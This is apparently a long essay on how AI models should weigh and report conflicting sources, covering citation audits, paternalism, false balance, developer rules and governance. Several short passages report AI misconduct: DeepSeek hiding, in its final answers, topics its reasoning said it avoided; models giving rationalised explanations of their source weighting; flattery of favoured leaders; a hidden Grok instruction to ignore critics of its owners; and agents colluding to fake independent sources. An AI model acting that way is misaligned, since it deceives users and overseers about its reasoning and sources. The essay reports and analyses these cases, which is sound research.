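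A model that has good reason to reject an official source must still decide what to believe instead. The CDC's revised page is a reason to trust the agency less on vaccines and autism, but it doesn't make the agency's loudest critics more credible. A model would do better to rely on the agency's earlier reviews and on other medical bodies that still use the same studies. It would have no reason to distrust the CDC's count of last winter's flu cases unless something similar had happened to that count.

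## Should the model pick a side or report the disagreement?

After weighing the registry against the posts, a model still has to decide how much of that comparison to share with the user. Suppose, as before, that the registry gives 1931 and two independent posts give 1934, so 1931 has an 80% chance of being correct. The model could give only 1931, give 1931 and cite the registry, report both years, or decline to answer.

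### Four answers to one question

| Response | What the user gains | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer: "1931" | A quick answer that is probably right | No sign of a conflict, and no source to check |
| Sourced answer: "1931, according to the civil registry" | A way to judge and check the claim | Still no sign that anyone gives 1934 |
| Full report: "The registry gives 1931. Two social media posts give 1934, but the registry is more likely to be right" | The conflict, and how the model weighed it | More to read, and a chance of picking the wrong year |
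| Refusal: "I can't tell which year is right" | Protection from a wrong answer | The loss of evidence that clearly favours one year |

The best choice depends on what the user will do with the year. Say that acting on the right year gains 1 point, acting on the wrong one loses L points, and checking first costs c points but always settles the matter. If the model's answer is right with probability p, acting on it immediately is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and checking first is worth 1 − c. So checking is better when

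$$c < (1-p)(1+L)$$

In a pub quiz with no penalty for errors (L = 0), if the model's answer has an 80% chance of being right (p), the user should give up at most 0.2 points to check it, so a bare answer is fine. If an error loses 50 times as many points as a right answer gains, checking is worth up to 10.2 points. The model usually has the better estimate of p, but only the user knows L and how many points checking would take (c). A bare answer leaves out p, which the user needs to decide whether to check.

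Refusing to answer also hides the disagreement, and it doesn't give the user a year either. If the user can't check the model's answer, acting on it is still better than doing nothing, unless a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. Models seldom refuse anyway, since most of the models Schuster's team tested gave little probability to abstaining.

Reporting both sides of a disagreement can do harm when the question is about a drug dose. Suppose a medicine's label gives 5 ml, two forum posts give 10 ml, and the label is right 99.5% of the time. If everyone follows the label, 0.5% take the wrong dose. If reporting both figures leads 2% of readers to choose the forum's, about 2.5% take the wrong dose, five times as many. Some readers would ask a pharmacist after seeing the conflict, but about 80% would have to do so to bring the errors back down to 0.5%.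 A better response gives the label's dose, names the label as the source and suggests confirming the dose with a pharmacist, without mentioning the forum's figure. If the user has already read the forum posts, omitting their figure doesn't help, and the model should explain why it is probably wrong.

When people are deciding how to vote, though, a full account of the disagreement is worth the extra reading. Before a vote on replacing a bridge, for example, the council might expect taxes to stay the same while a residents' group expects them to rise. An assistant that gives a million voters only the council's estimate pushes them all in the same direction, so if the estimate is wrong, their mistakes won't cancel out. Voters may also be deciding how far to trust the council. But a voter who only wants to know when the polls close needs just a time and a source.

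### Steering people for their own good

Epistemic paternalism means steering what people believe for their own good without consulting them. Goldman defended it in a 1991 article of that name. In his central example, a judge keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. The jurors then have less evidence but may reach a more accurate verdict. Goldman thought such control could also be justified in schools and the news, depending partly on how good the controller's judgement is. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify having a model leave out fifty copied posts that give 1934, since people tend to believe what they see repeated.

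Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), counts a practice as paternalistic in this sense if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims to improve their beliefs. He defends such interference on the grounds that overconfident people underestimate their own biases and turn down the help they need, so voluntary remedies often fail. But he requires evidence that makes it highly likely that the interference will leave some people better informed and nobody worse informed. Hiding the 1934 posts fails that test, because there is a 20% chance that it would hide the truth from everyone who asked.

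The autonomy objection is that adults are entitled to make up their own minds, even badly, and that hiding evidence from them treats them as unfit to judge it. John Stuart Mill raised a more practical objection in *On Liberty*, that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong. For example, a model that hid paediatricians' objections to the CDC's revised autism page to avoid confusing parents would have shielded a misleading page from criticism.

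Giving one answer without mentioning the disagreement is usually not paternalistic. Someone who asks for a year has asked the model to choose one, whereas jurors never ask the judge to filter their evidence. Leaving out 1934 to keep the answer short is also different from leaving it out for fear that the user will believe it. It is paternalistic, though, if the user asks what all the sources say and the model withholds some of them for the user's own good.

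Users can't reasonably expect a model to avoid selection altogether, because every summary selects. Even a full report of the disagreement puts the registry first, calls the other sources "social media posts", and leaves out whatever came fortieth in the search results. Listing every page would leave the choice to the search engine's ranking, and refusing to answer would leave users with whichever year they saw first. Users can reasonably demand that the model not conceal how it selected.

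### Giving a claim too much room or too little

Reporting both sides can misstate the evidence. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, though climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided. The reporters were following a norm of fairness that suits an argument between two parties, but here it produced false balance, which means treating a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one.

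Reporting how many experts take each side may not be enough to prevent a false impression of an even split. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they had seen the numbers. A model that reports a 97-to-3 split and then writes a paragraph for each side could mislead its readers in the same way, so the space it gives each side matters as well as the numbers.

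The opposite mistake is false consensus, in which a summary presents a disputed claim as settled. An assistant would have made this mistake in April 2020 if it had reported that COVID-19 was not airborne without mentioning the specialists who disagreed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides some evidence of how often summaries could make this mistake. The study ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,491 overviews containing 98,020 separate claims. For 1.39% of the claims, or about 1,360, the pages that the overview cited disagreed with each other, so up to 18% of the overviews could contain such a claim. These figures leave out any disagreement on pages that the overviews didn't cite.

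*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that research agents report contradictions rather than gloss over them. This can't apply to every contradiction, since most geography answers don't need to mention the flat-Earth theory. The inequality above suggests mentioning a rival claim only if knowing about it could change what the user does. A 3% chance of error can matter when the user is choosing a drug dose but not when they are answering a quiz question. If a user asks about a fringe claim, the model has to address it and say that it has little support.

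### Do users look at the sources?

Users rarely open the pages that an AI answer cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page had an AI Overview, the participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the search. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so overviews seem to cause some of the drop.

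People report clicking on links more often than this. In a British survey that Reeves describes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so this is more than four in ten of those users. Both figures are self-reported and concern news, which people may read more closely than a simple fact such as a bridge's opening date.

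The Reuters Institute also found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. For these users, the model's source preferences affect both which claim appears in the answer and whether they trust the claim's source.

Even users with a reason to check sources often don't. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had twelve students judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. For every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but *Seeing to Think?* (2026) found a similar pattern: changing how an assistant displayed its sources changed how people browsed them, but full-text clicks stayed below one per round.

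### Does showing a source's quality change what people believe?

Naming a source might still help users, because they can read the words "civil registry" without clicking on anything. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to pick the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Explanations, including those that showed the information's source, steered people towards the better answer. The clarity of the answer and people's existing beliefs also influenced them.

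Telling people how confident a chatbot is, or what its sources are, seems to have little effect on their trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the answers at first, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

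Longer exposure to source ratings doesn't seem to do much more. In a 2022 field experiment, Kevin Aslett and colleagues had Americans install a browser extension that displayed NewsGuard's ratings next to links. On average, the ratings improved neither the quality of the news people read nor the accuracy of their beliefs, though the heaviest readers of unreliable news did move to somewhat better sites.

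Confidence percentages can also confuse people. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. A user may therefore learn more from "The registry is more likely to be right, but two posts disagree" than from "80% confident". Because so few people follow links, the model has to state the disagreement in the same sentence as the year.

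### Do the citations support the answer?

Naming the registry helps only if the registry gives 1931. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Some invented links, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. An October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found sourcing problems in 31% of assistants' responses, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

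More recent audits have checked individual claims against the cited pages. Xu and colleagues found that the pages supported 89% of the claims in Google's overviews, contradicted 2.7% and didn't mention 7.0%. For the rest, the pages conflicted. The researchers couldn't check social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim in doubt, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11% to about 5%.

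Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, got a much lower figure when it tested the same product for the *New York Times*. About 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The sources backed 67% of individual claims. Oumi used deliberately hard trivia questions and compared each claim with the passage the overview linked to, rather than the whole page, which probably explains part of the gap. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

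Google's AI Overviews can become more accurate while their citations get worse. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Users could wrongly conclude that one of those answers was false if they checked the links, or credit a source with something it doesn't contain if they didn't.

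Citations in longer research reports are less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with three open ones. For the first eleven, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. GPT-5.4's fell from 79% when it could make two tool calls to 17% when it could make 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

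An AI model judged the citations. The researchers' software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so some failures may be sentences the citation was never meant to cover. Other tests have found better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions scores of 78% to 94% on one benchmark, though the best system on another reached only 65%.

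Better sources won't fix this on their own, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources had little to do with whether they supported its claims. Suppose a model always picks a registry that is right 90% of the time, but the model misreports one entry in nine. The years it attributes to the registry will be right only about 80% of the time.

### Google DeepMind's framework

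In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues from Google DeepMind and Google Research ask what would justify trust in AI agents that gather and pass on knowledge with little supervision. They say an agent needs three properties, and that the systems around it must also supply provenance.

| Requirement | What it involves | What it could mean for the bridge |
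|---|---|---|
| Competence | Telling fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognising a firm consensus despite vocal dissent | Treating a registry entry and a recollection as different kinds of evidence |
| Falsifiability | Showing, on request, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion | Adding that a dated photograph of a 1934 opening would change the answer |
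| Virtuous conduct | Being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its beliefs | Not presenting an 80% probability as certainty |
| Provenance | Secure records of who made a piece of content, and with what tools | Revealing that fifty posts came from one account |

The framework favours something close to the sourced answer, with the full report available on request. Its competence requirement guards against both false consensus and false balance, because the agent has to explain why a debate exists and notice when there isn't a serious one. Models handle repetition badly, and provenance records could help. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents might collude by producing content that seems to come from many independent sources, which these records would help to expose.

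But provenance shows who made a claim, not whether it is true, as the team acknowledges. The CDC's revised page, for example, would pass any test of origin. Falsifiability has a similar problem, because the weights a model reports giving its sources may not be the ones it used. Marchal and colleagues concede that current models' explanations are often after-the-fact rationalisations. In the Learn2Discern experiments, models' answers only loosely followed their own ratings of the sources. A model could therefore tell a user that it had trusted the registry when its answer had depended on the order of the documents.

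The framework doesn't rank sources, though some of its proposals require a ranking. The team suggests interfaces could mark claims from a peer-reviewed consensus differently from claims put together from blogs. It also proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of vetted material that would serve as a reference for what is true. Someone would have to decide which sources get the better mark and which documents enter the collections.

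Marchal and colleagues also leave the dispute over paternalism open. They discuss a user who wants to explore the flat-Earth theory and might find constant corrections unhelpful. They tentatively propose a fixed minimum standard for every agent, such as refusing content that poses a clear and immediate risk to public health. Beyond that, the agent would add context by default and leave the user in control. They also raise the governance question of whether users could choose among models with different epistemic standards.

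The hardest judgement in the framework is whether a consensus is firm enough for a model to treat dissent as fringe. In April 2020, a model could have classed the scientists who thought COVID-19 was airborne either as vocal dissenters from the WHO's position or as one side of a real debate, and the framework has no rule for choosing between the two.

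## Who should set the ordering?

AI companies and governments have already written rules about how language models should treat sources. Under most of these rules, a model should prefer reliable sources but has to determine for itself which sources are reliable.

### The rules so far

Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't automatically put official sources first. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They write that when Claude reads search results and other material, it might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites, though they don't list any.

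These passages would allow Claude to reject the CDC's revised page on autism, but they would also allow a model with worse judgement to reject the accurate page it replaced. Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement because strict rules can't cover every case. But Askell and Carlsmith think rules make more sense where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Weighing sources may be such a case, since website owners already rewrite their pages to attract AI search tools.

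A published rule would also show those owners what to imitate. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that people can get around rules more easily than broad standards. They add that broad standards give more power to whoever applies them. In court that is usually a judge, but for Claude it is the model and the people who decide which of its answers training should reward. Mor and colleagues also find it unclear what Anthropic's more specific guidelines are based on, and any advice on weighing search results would probably appear in those guidelines.

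An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, described objectivity as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". A model following that instruction has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the Model Spec around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That value covers the model's own statements more than its choice of sources. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar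 in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI also lets others set part of the ordering. Under an older version of its Model Spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers could override most of the guidelines. A company could therefore build a legal assistant that relies only on court records.

xAI publishes some of the standing instructions it gives Grok. In July 2025, they told Grok to find diverse sources representing all parties when it analysed current events, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". They added that Grok need not repeat this to the user. The instruction singled out the media for suspicion but didn't mention opinions in posts on X, the social network that xAI owned. It covered opinions and not facts, so Grok had to tell the two apart.

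In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also avoid favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The order doesn't define reliable information. It applies only to government purchases, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it easier to comply for all its customers.

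| Rule | What it settles about sources | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Official status alone doesn't make a claim true, and unreliable websites deserve scepticism | Which websites are unreliable, and when the evidence justifies contradicting an official body |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (earlier wording) | Significant viewpoints should come from reliable sources | Which viewpoints are significant, and which sources are reliable |
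| xAI's instructions (July 2025) | Opinions in the media are probably biased | How far to discount them, and whether to discount other people's opinions too |
| US federal order | Accuracy and scientific inquiry take priority over ideology | What counts as reliable information |

A model could believe the CDC's revised page or reject it and still claim to be following any of these rules.

### Two explanations for a political skew

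Language models' choices of sources can be politically skewed. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected news articles from 2024 and labelled them as left-leaning or right-leaning. Language models consistently cited left-leaning sources at notably higher rates than conventional search methods retrieved them.

In controlled experiments, Dai and colleagues traced the difference to the outlets' names rather than the articles' content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggled to identify an article's politics from its text. That fits the AllSides experiment by Khan's team, although those models tended to disfavor right-leaning articles even without names.

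Models may favour left-leaning outlets because of the outlets' politics, or because they favour accurate outlets and more of those lean left. Swapping outlet names can't distinguish between these explanations, since the swap would change the model's choice in either case. Comparing models with conventional search methods doesn't help either, because those methods select pages for relevance rather than accuracy.

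Suppose 80 of 100 left-leaning outlets and 50 of 100 right-leaning ones are accurate. One model cites accurate outlets 60% of the time and inaccurate ones 20% of the time, whatever their politics. Another ignores accuracy and cites left-leaning outlets more often.

| Share of outlets cited (left-leaning / right-leaning) | Model that follows accuracy | Model that follows politics |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate outlets | 60% / 60% | 52% / 40% |
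| Inaccurate outlets | 20% / 20% | 52% / 40% |
| All outlets | 52% / 40% | 52% / 40% |

The two models have the same overall skew, but only the second is skewed among equally accurate outlets. Researchers could look for this by comparing outlets whose claims turned out to be true equally often. They would need to check the claims rather than rely on professional ratings, which would only show whether the model shares the raters' views. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% takes about 200 checked claims per outlet, so a study of 100 outlets would require 20,000.

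An easier test would use invented outlets that differ only in their politics. If left-leaning outlets are more likely to be accurate, there is some reason for a model to favour an unknown left-leaning outlet over an unknown right-leaning one. That reason should almost disappear once the model is shown each outlet's track record. Suppose accurate outlets are right 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 60%, and the model is shown that both outlets were right on 18 of 20 claims. Using the proportions above, the probability that an outlet is accurate rises from 80% to 99.7% for the left-leaning one, and from 50% to 98.9% for the right-leaning one. A model that still strongly preferred the left-leaning outlet would be biased.

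Existing evidence suggests both explanations may be partly right. In 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported that Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended afterwards as users who had shared pro-Biden ones. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites, so a neutral rule against low-quality news would have affected the two groups unequally. But most of the models Yang and Menczer tested favoured left-leaning sites even compared with human ratings of credibility. Real differences in quality can't explain that unless the human raters had underrated those sites.

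### Do models side with their home countries?

Models might also favour the governments of the countries they come from. *Do language models favor their home countries?* tested this by asking DeepSeek, GPT-4o mini, Grok and a model from the French company Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on several issues. It collected between 1,200 and 10,000 sets of answers from each model.

Every model rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek, which is Chinese, gave Xi Jinping a favourable rating, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi. Mistral's model didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very favourably, although Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had criticised him.

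DeepSeek also rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, which suggests that models absorb opinions from the text they learn from. Deliberate restrictions may also affect its ratings. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answers didn't mention them, so a reader who saw only the answer wouldn't know that the model had avoided anything.

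The study measured opinions of leaders and countries, so it can't show whether the models prefer their own countries' newspapers or government agencies. It found that GPT and DeepSeek were more likely to agree with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated highly. A model's opinion of a government could similarly affect how readily it believes that government's claims, but testing this would require attributing the same claim to different governments.

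### Developers

Developers have a strong practical case for setting the ordering, because their models will favour some sources whether or not anyone intends it. Developers choose the training data, the search system and the standing instructions, and they can test a change before releasing it. Anthropic argues that it can see patterns across many conversations that wouldn't show up in one. A rating company or a public panel would still need a developer to put its ordering into the model.

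The main objection is that developers can change the ordering to serve their own interests without telling anyone. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok 3 to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it, and an xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval. Users could find the instruction because Grok displayed it when asked. If xAI had trained the same preference into the model, there would have been no instruction to find.

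Commercial interests could affect the ordering more subtly. OpenAI has licensing agreements with publishers including Axel Springer, News Corp and the *Financial Times*. Such agreements give a developer a reason to cite its partners, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a partner appeared more often because of its quality or because of the agreement.

Competition between developers limits their power only if users can compare orderings, and at present they mostly can't. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They ask Claude to help people reason and weigh evidence for themselves, but this is hard to do when users never see the rejected sources.

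### Professional raters

Model developers could leave the job of judging sources to rating companies. NewsGuard, for example, publishes its criteria, explains its scores and lets publishers challenge them. A publisher that thinks a language model has underrated it usually gets no explanation and has nobody to appeal to.

Raters have their own interests. NewsGuard publishes audits of chatbots that repeat false claims, and it also sells AI companies data that could help prevent those mistakes. The company benefits when its audits make the problem look serious, though that doesn't make the audits wrong. If several developers buy the same ratings, a mistake in one score can also affect all their products. Five assistants that avoid the same site may all be relying on one rater.

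Raters are also vulnerable to political pressure, as NewsGuard's dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows. In 2025, the FTC began investigating NewsGuard and attached conditions to a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard contends that those conditions prevent the merged group from using its ratings.

NewsGuard sued in February 2026. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) describes the FTC's actions as retaliation on behalf of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster unhappy with its score, and the ratings as opinions that the First Amendment protects. Techdirt has long criticized the campaign against NewsGuard, so its account is not neutral.

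The FTC treats the way advertisers avoid certain outlets as a competition problem. In April 2026, the FTC and a coalition of states took action against what the agency called collusion between the largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). The case between NewsGuard and the FTC has since reached a federal appeals court in Washington, where judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused the company (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

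Both sides could be partly right, since a rating can be a protected opinion even if buyers break competition law by agreeing to act on it. Similarly, an AI developer makes an editorial choice when it uses ratings to choose its sources, but it could face an accusation of collusion if it agrees with other developers to exclude the same outlets. Whatever the courts decide, a rater that depends on a few large customers can lose much of its influence if a regulator pressures them.

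### Governments

Governments can require all developers in a country to follow the same rules. Voters can remove a government whose rules they dislike, and courts can review what officials do, but users have no comparable way to remove the people who decide which sources ChatGPT cites. A government also has to choose the software its own staff use, so it can't avoid setting some standards for AI.

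However, a government that set the ordering would be ranking its own agencies as sources. The administration that ordered federal AI systems to prioritise scientific inquiry also replaced the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. If an agency bought a model that called the new page misleading, officials could call the model biased, and the developer could argue that the order required that answer. Federal guidance allows agencies to end contracts with companies whose models don't comply, so a developer has a financial reason to avoid the dispute by making its model agree with the page.

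The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems, and accepted public comments on it until the end of July 2026. Techdirt's *unfair and deceptive*, which is critical of the proposal, predicts that the agency would use the policy to punish models for answers it considers "woke", and reports that a former FTC lawyer sarcastically requested a quarterly "schedule of values". But the FTC, which would judge the accuracy of models, is already in a dispute with a company that judges the accuracy of news sites.

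Where courts and the press are weaker, a government can go much further. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese model that ranked foreign reporting above official statements on a sensitive subject could get its developer into trouble, even if the reporting were accurate.

A government could regulate orderings without choosing one, for example by requiring developers to disclose which ratings they buy, which publishers they pay or take payment from, and when they change how their products select sources. This would avoid most of the conflict of interest. Under Loi's test of what people could reasonably reject, an opposition party would have good grounds to reject a government's ranking of itself, but much weaker grounds to reject a disclosure rule that applied to every developer.

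### Users choosing for themselves

Users could also set their own orderings. The best argument for this is that adults are entitled to decide whom to believe, and they often know what they need. A historian studying wartime propaganda, for example, may want sources she knows are unreliable. If each user set their own ordering, no company or government could change everyone's at once.

OpenAI's latest Model Spec seems to support this approach. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of a user's decision as one the user has already made. For sources, this would mean that a model told to rely on one newspaper could warn the user against doing so but should still follow the instruction.

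People may choose sources that agree with them and mistake the agreement for evidence. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that a new bridge will raise local taxes. She tells her assistant to use five outlets that share her politics. Each outlet has a 95% chance of predicting a rise if taxes will go up and an 85% chance if they won't, so each prediction has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.12. If all five independently predict a rise, her confidence should increase to 72%. But if she treats each outlet as a neutral source that is right 70% of the time, she will be 99% sure.

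An outlet gives much stronger evidence when it reports against its own side, like the tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful. A voter who drops outlets when they disagree with her will therefore lose her most informative reports.

In 2023, Ronald Robertson and colleagues compared the news that Google showed people during two American elections with the news those people chose to read, and found that their choices were more partisan than their search results. An ordering based on what users like could therefore be more partisan than the default.

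The effect on people's beliefs is less certain. For three months in 2020, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that more than 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users' political attitudes didn't measurably change. But removing some agreeable posts for three months may not reverse views that people have held for years. An assistant that answers every question from a user's favourite outlets could also have a stronger effect than a social media feed.

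A developer could reduce this danger without overriding the user. The assistant could answer from the chosen sources and add a sentence when a source outside the list has strong evidence against the answer. The voter would still control her list but would learn that the council's published budget contradicts the answer. Users could turn these notices off, so the notices would protect people from isolating themselves by accident more than on purpose.

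### Asking the public

In public deliberation, a representative group of people would study the problem, hear from experts and agree on an ordering or a method for producing one. The best argument for this approach is legitimacy. The participants would have no rating business to protect or election to win, and people who disagreed with the result could at least see that people like them had taken part.

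Survey evidence suggests that the public would easily agree on the general principle. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 299 American users of language models about the three axioms behind Learn2Discern, including that a model should move further towards a claim when its source is more reliable. The sample matched the US population on age and sex, and participants first had to show they understood how models look things up and what a knowledge conflict is. For each axiom, they rated how far they agreed with it, whether they would trust a model less if it broke the axiom, and whether they would use that model less. All nine average ratings were above the midpoint, and responses were generally similar across political parties.

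But the survey didn't establish which sources are reliable. "Reliable" implies that a source is likely to be right, so few people would want a model to give reliable sources less weight. People disagree much more about particular outlets. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 65% of Republicans trusted Fox News for political news, while 61% of Democrats distrusted it. For CNN, 67% of Democrats trusted it and 58% of Republicans distrusted it. Supporters of both parties could endorse the axiom and still want models to rank these outlets in opposite orders.

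A politically balanced group can produce a sensible ranking of news sites. In 2019, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had nearly 2,000 Americans rate how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. Both groups trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake ones, though they disagreed about some of the best-known sites.

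People tend to distrust sites they have never heard of. This helps the method identify fake news sites, most of which are obscure, but it also penalises good sources with few readers. The retired engineer's website on local bridges would do badly in such a survey, while the popular travel site that gets the date wrong might do well. A public ranking can therefore reward popularity even though it asks people about trust. Deliberation could help if participants had time to examine unfamiliar sources, but no panel could examine every website that a model might read.

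In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting rules overlapped with about half of Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity. A model trained on them performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less social bias. So a developer can train a model on rules chosen by the public, although these participants chose broad principles rather than a ranking of sources. An American panel would also have no obvious right to decide how models treat sources in India or Brazil.

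A panel may be better suited to judging the consequences of mistakes than the accuracy of individual sources. Researchers can check a registry's records to find out how often it is right about opening dates. But whether wrongly rejecting sound vaccine advice is worse than repeating an official error, and by how much, depends partly on what people value. That judgment determines how strong the evidence must be before a model overrides an official source. A panel could set that threshold without ranking newspapers, and researchers could then test whether a developer's model follows it.

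## How could a source ordering be built into a model, and at what cost?

To make a model rank registries above rumour accounts, a developer can change the text the model learns from, the search system that picks its pages, or the way it reads those pages. Instructions added at the reading stage are the easiest to write and withdraw, but models often fail to follow them.

### Choosing and labelling the training text

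The bluntest method is to leave some sources out of training and repeat others. OpenAI did both for GPT-3 in 2020. Training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but used less than half of a much larger, filtered collection of web pages. The filtering depended partly on popularity. It kept pages that resembled a reference set, and part of that set consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes.

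Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of that filter on American high school newspapers in 2022. It favoured papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not match measures of factual accuracy. A developer who filters for "quality" may therefore build in a source ordering without meaning to.

Training can also favour correct answers without ranking sources. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) preferred the right answer 59% of the time when the errors were random, while models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. One plausible reason is that right answers follow a pattern that random errors lack. This advantage may disappear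 when the errors have a pattern too, as they would if every careless visitor copied 1934 from the same plaque.

Developers usually strip out information about where a document came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model must then tell sources apart mainly by style, which anyone can imitate. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text. Models learned faster, and adding an address to a later prompt changed how they behaved. Scrambled addresses also helped, so the main benefit came from showing the model which documents belonged together.

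Labels that grade documents seem to help less than web addresses do. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (pieces of words) to match one trained on 100 billion without them, but quality scores made no noticeable difference. Those scores measured educational quality, so a reliability score might do better. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also found that training with labels made models worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text they were reading.

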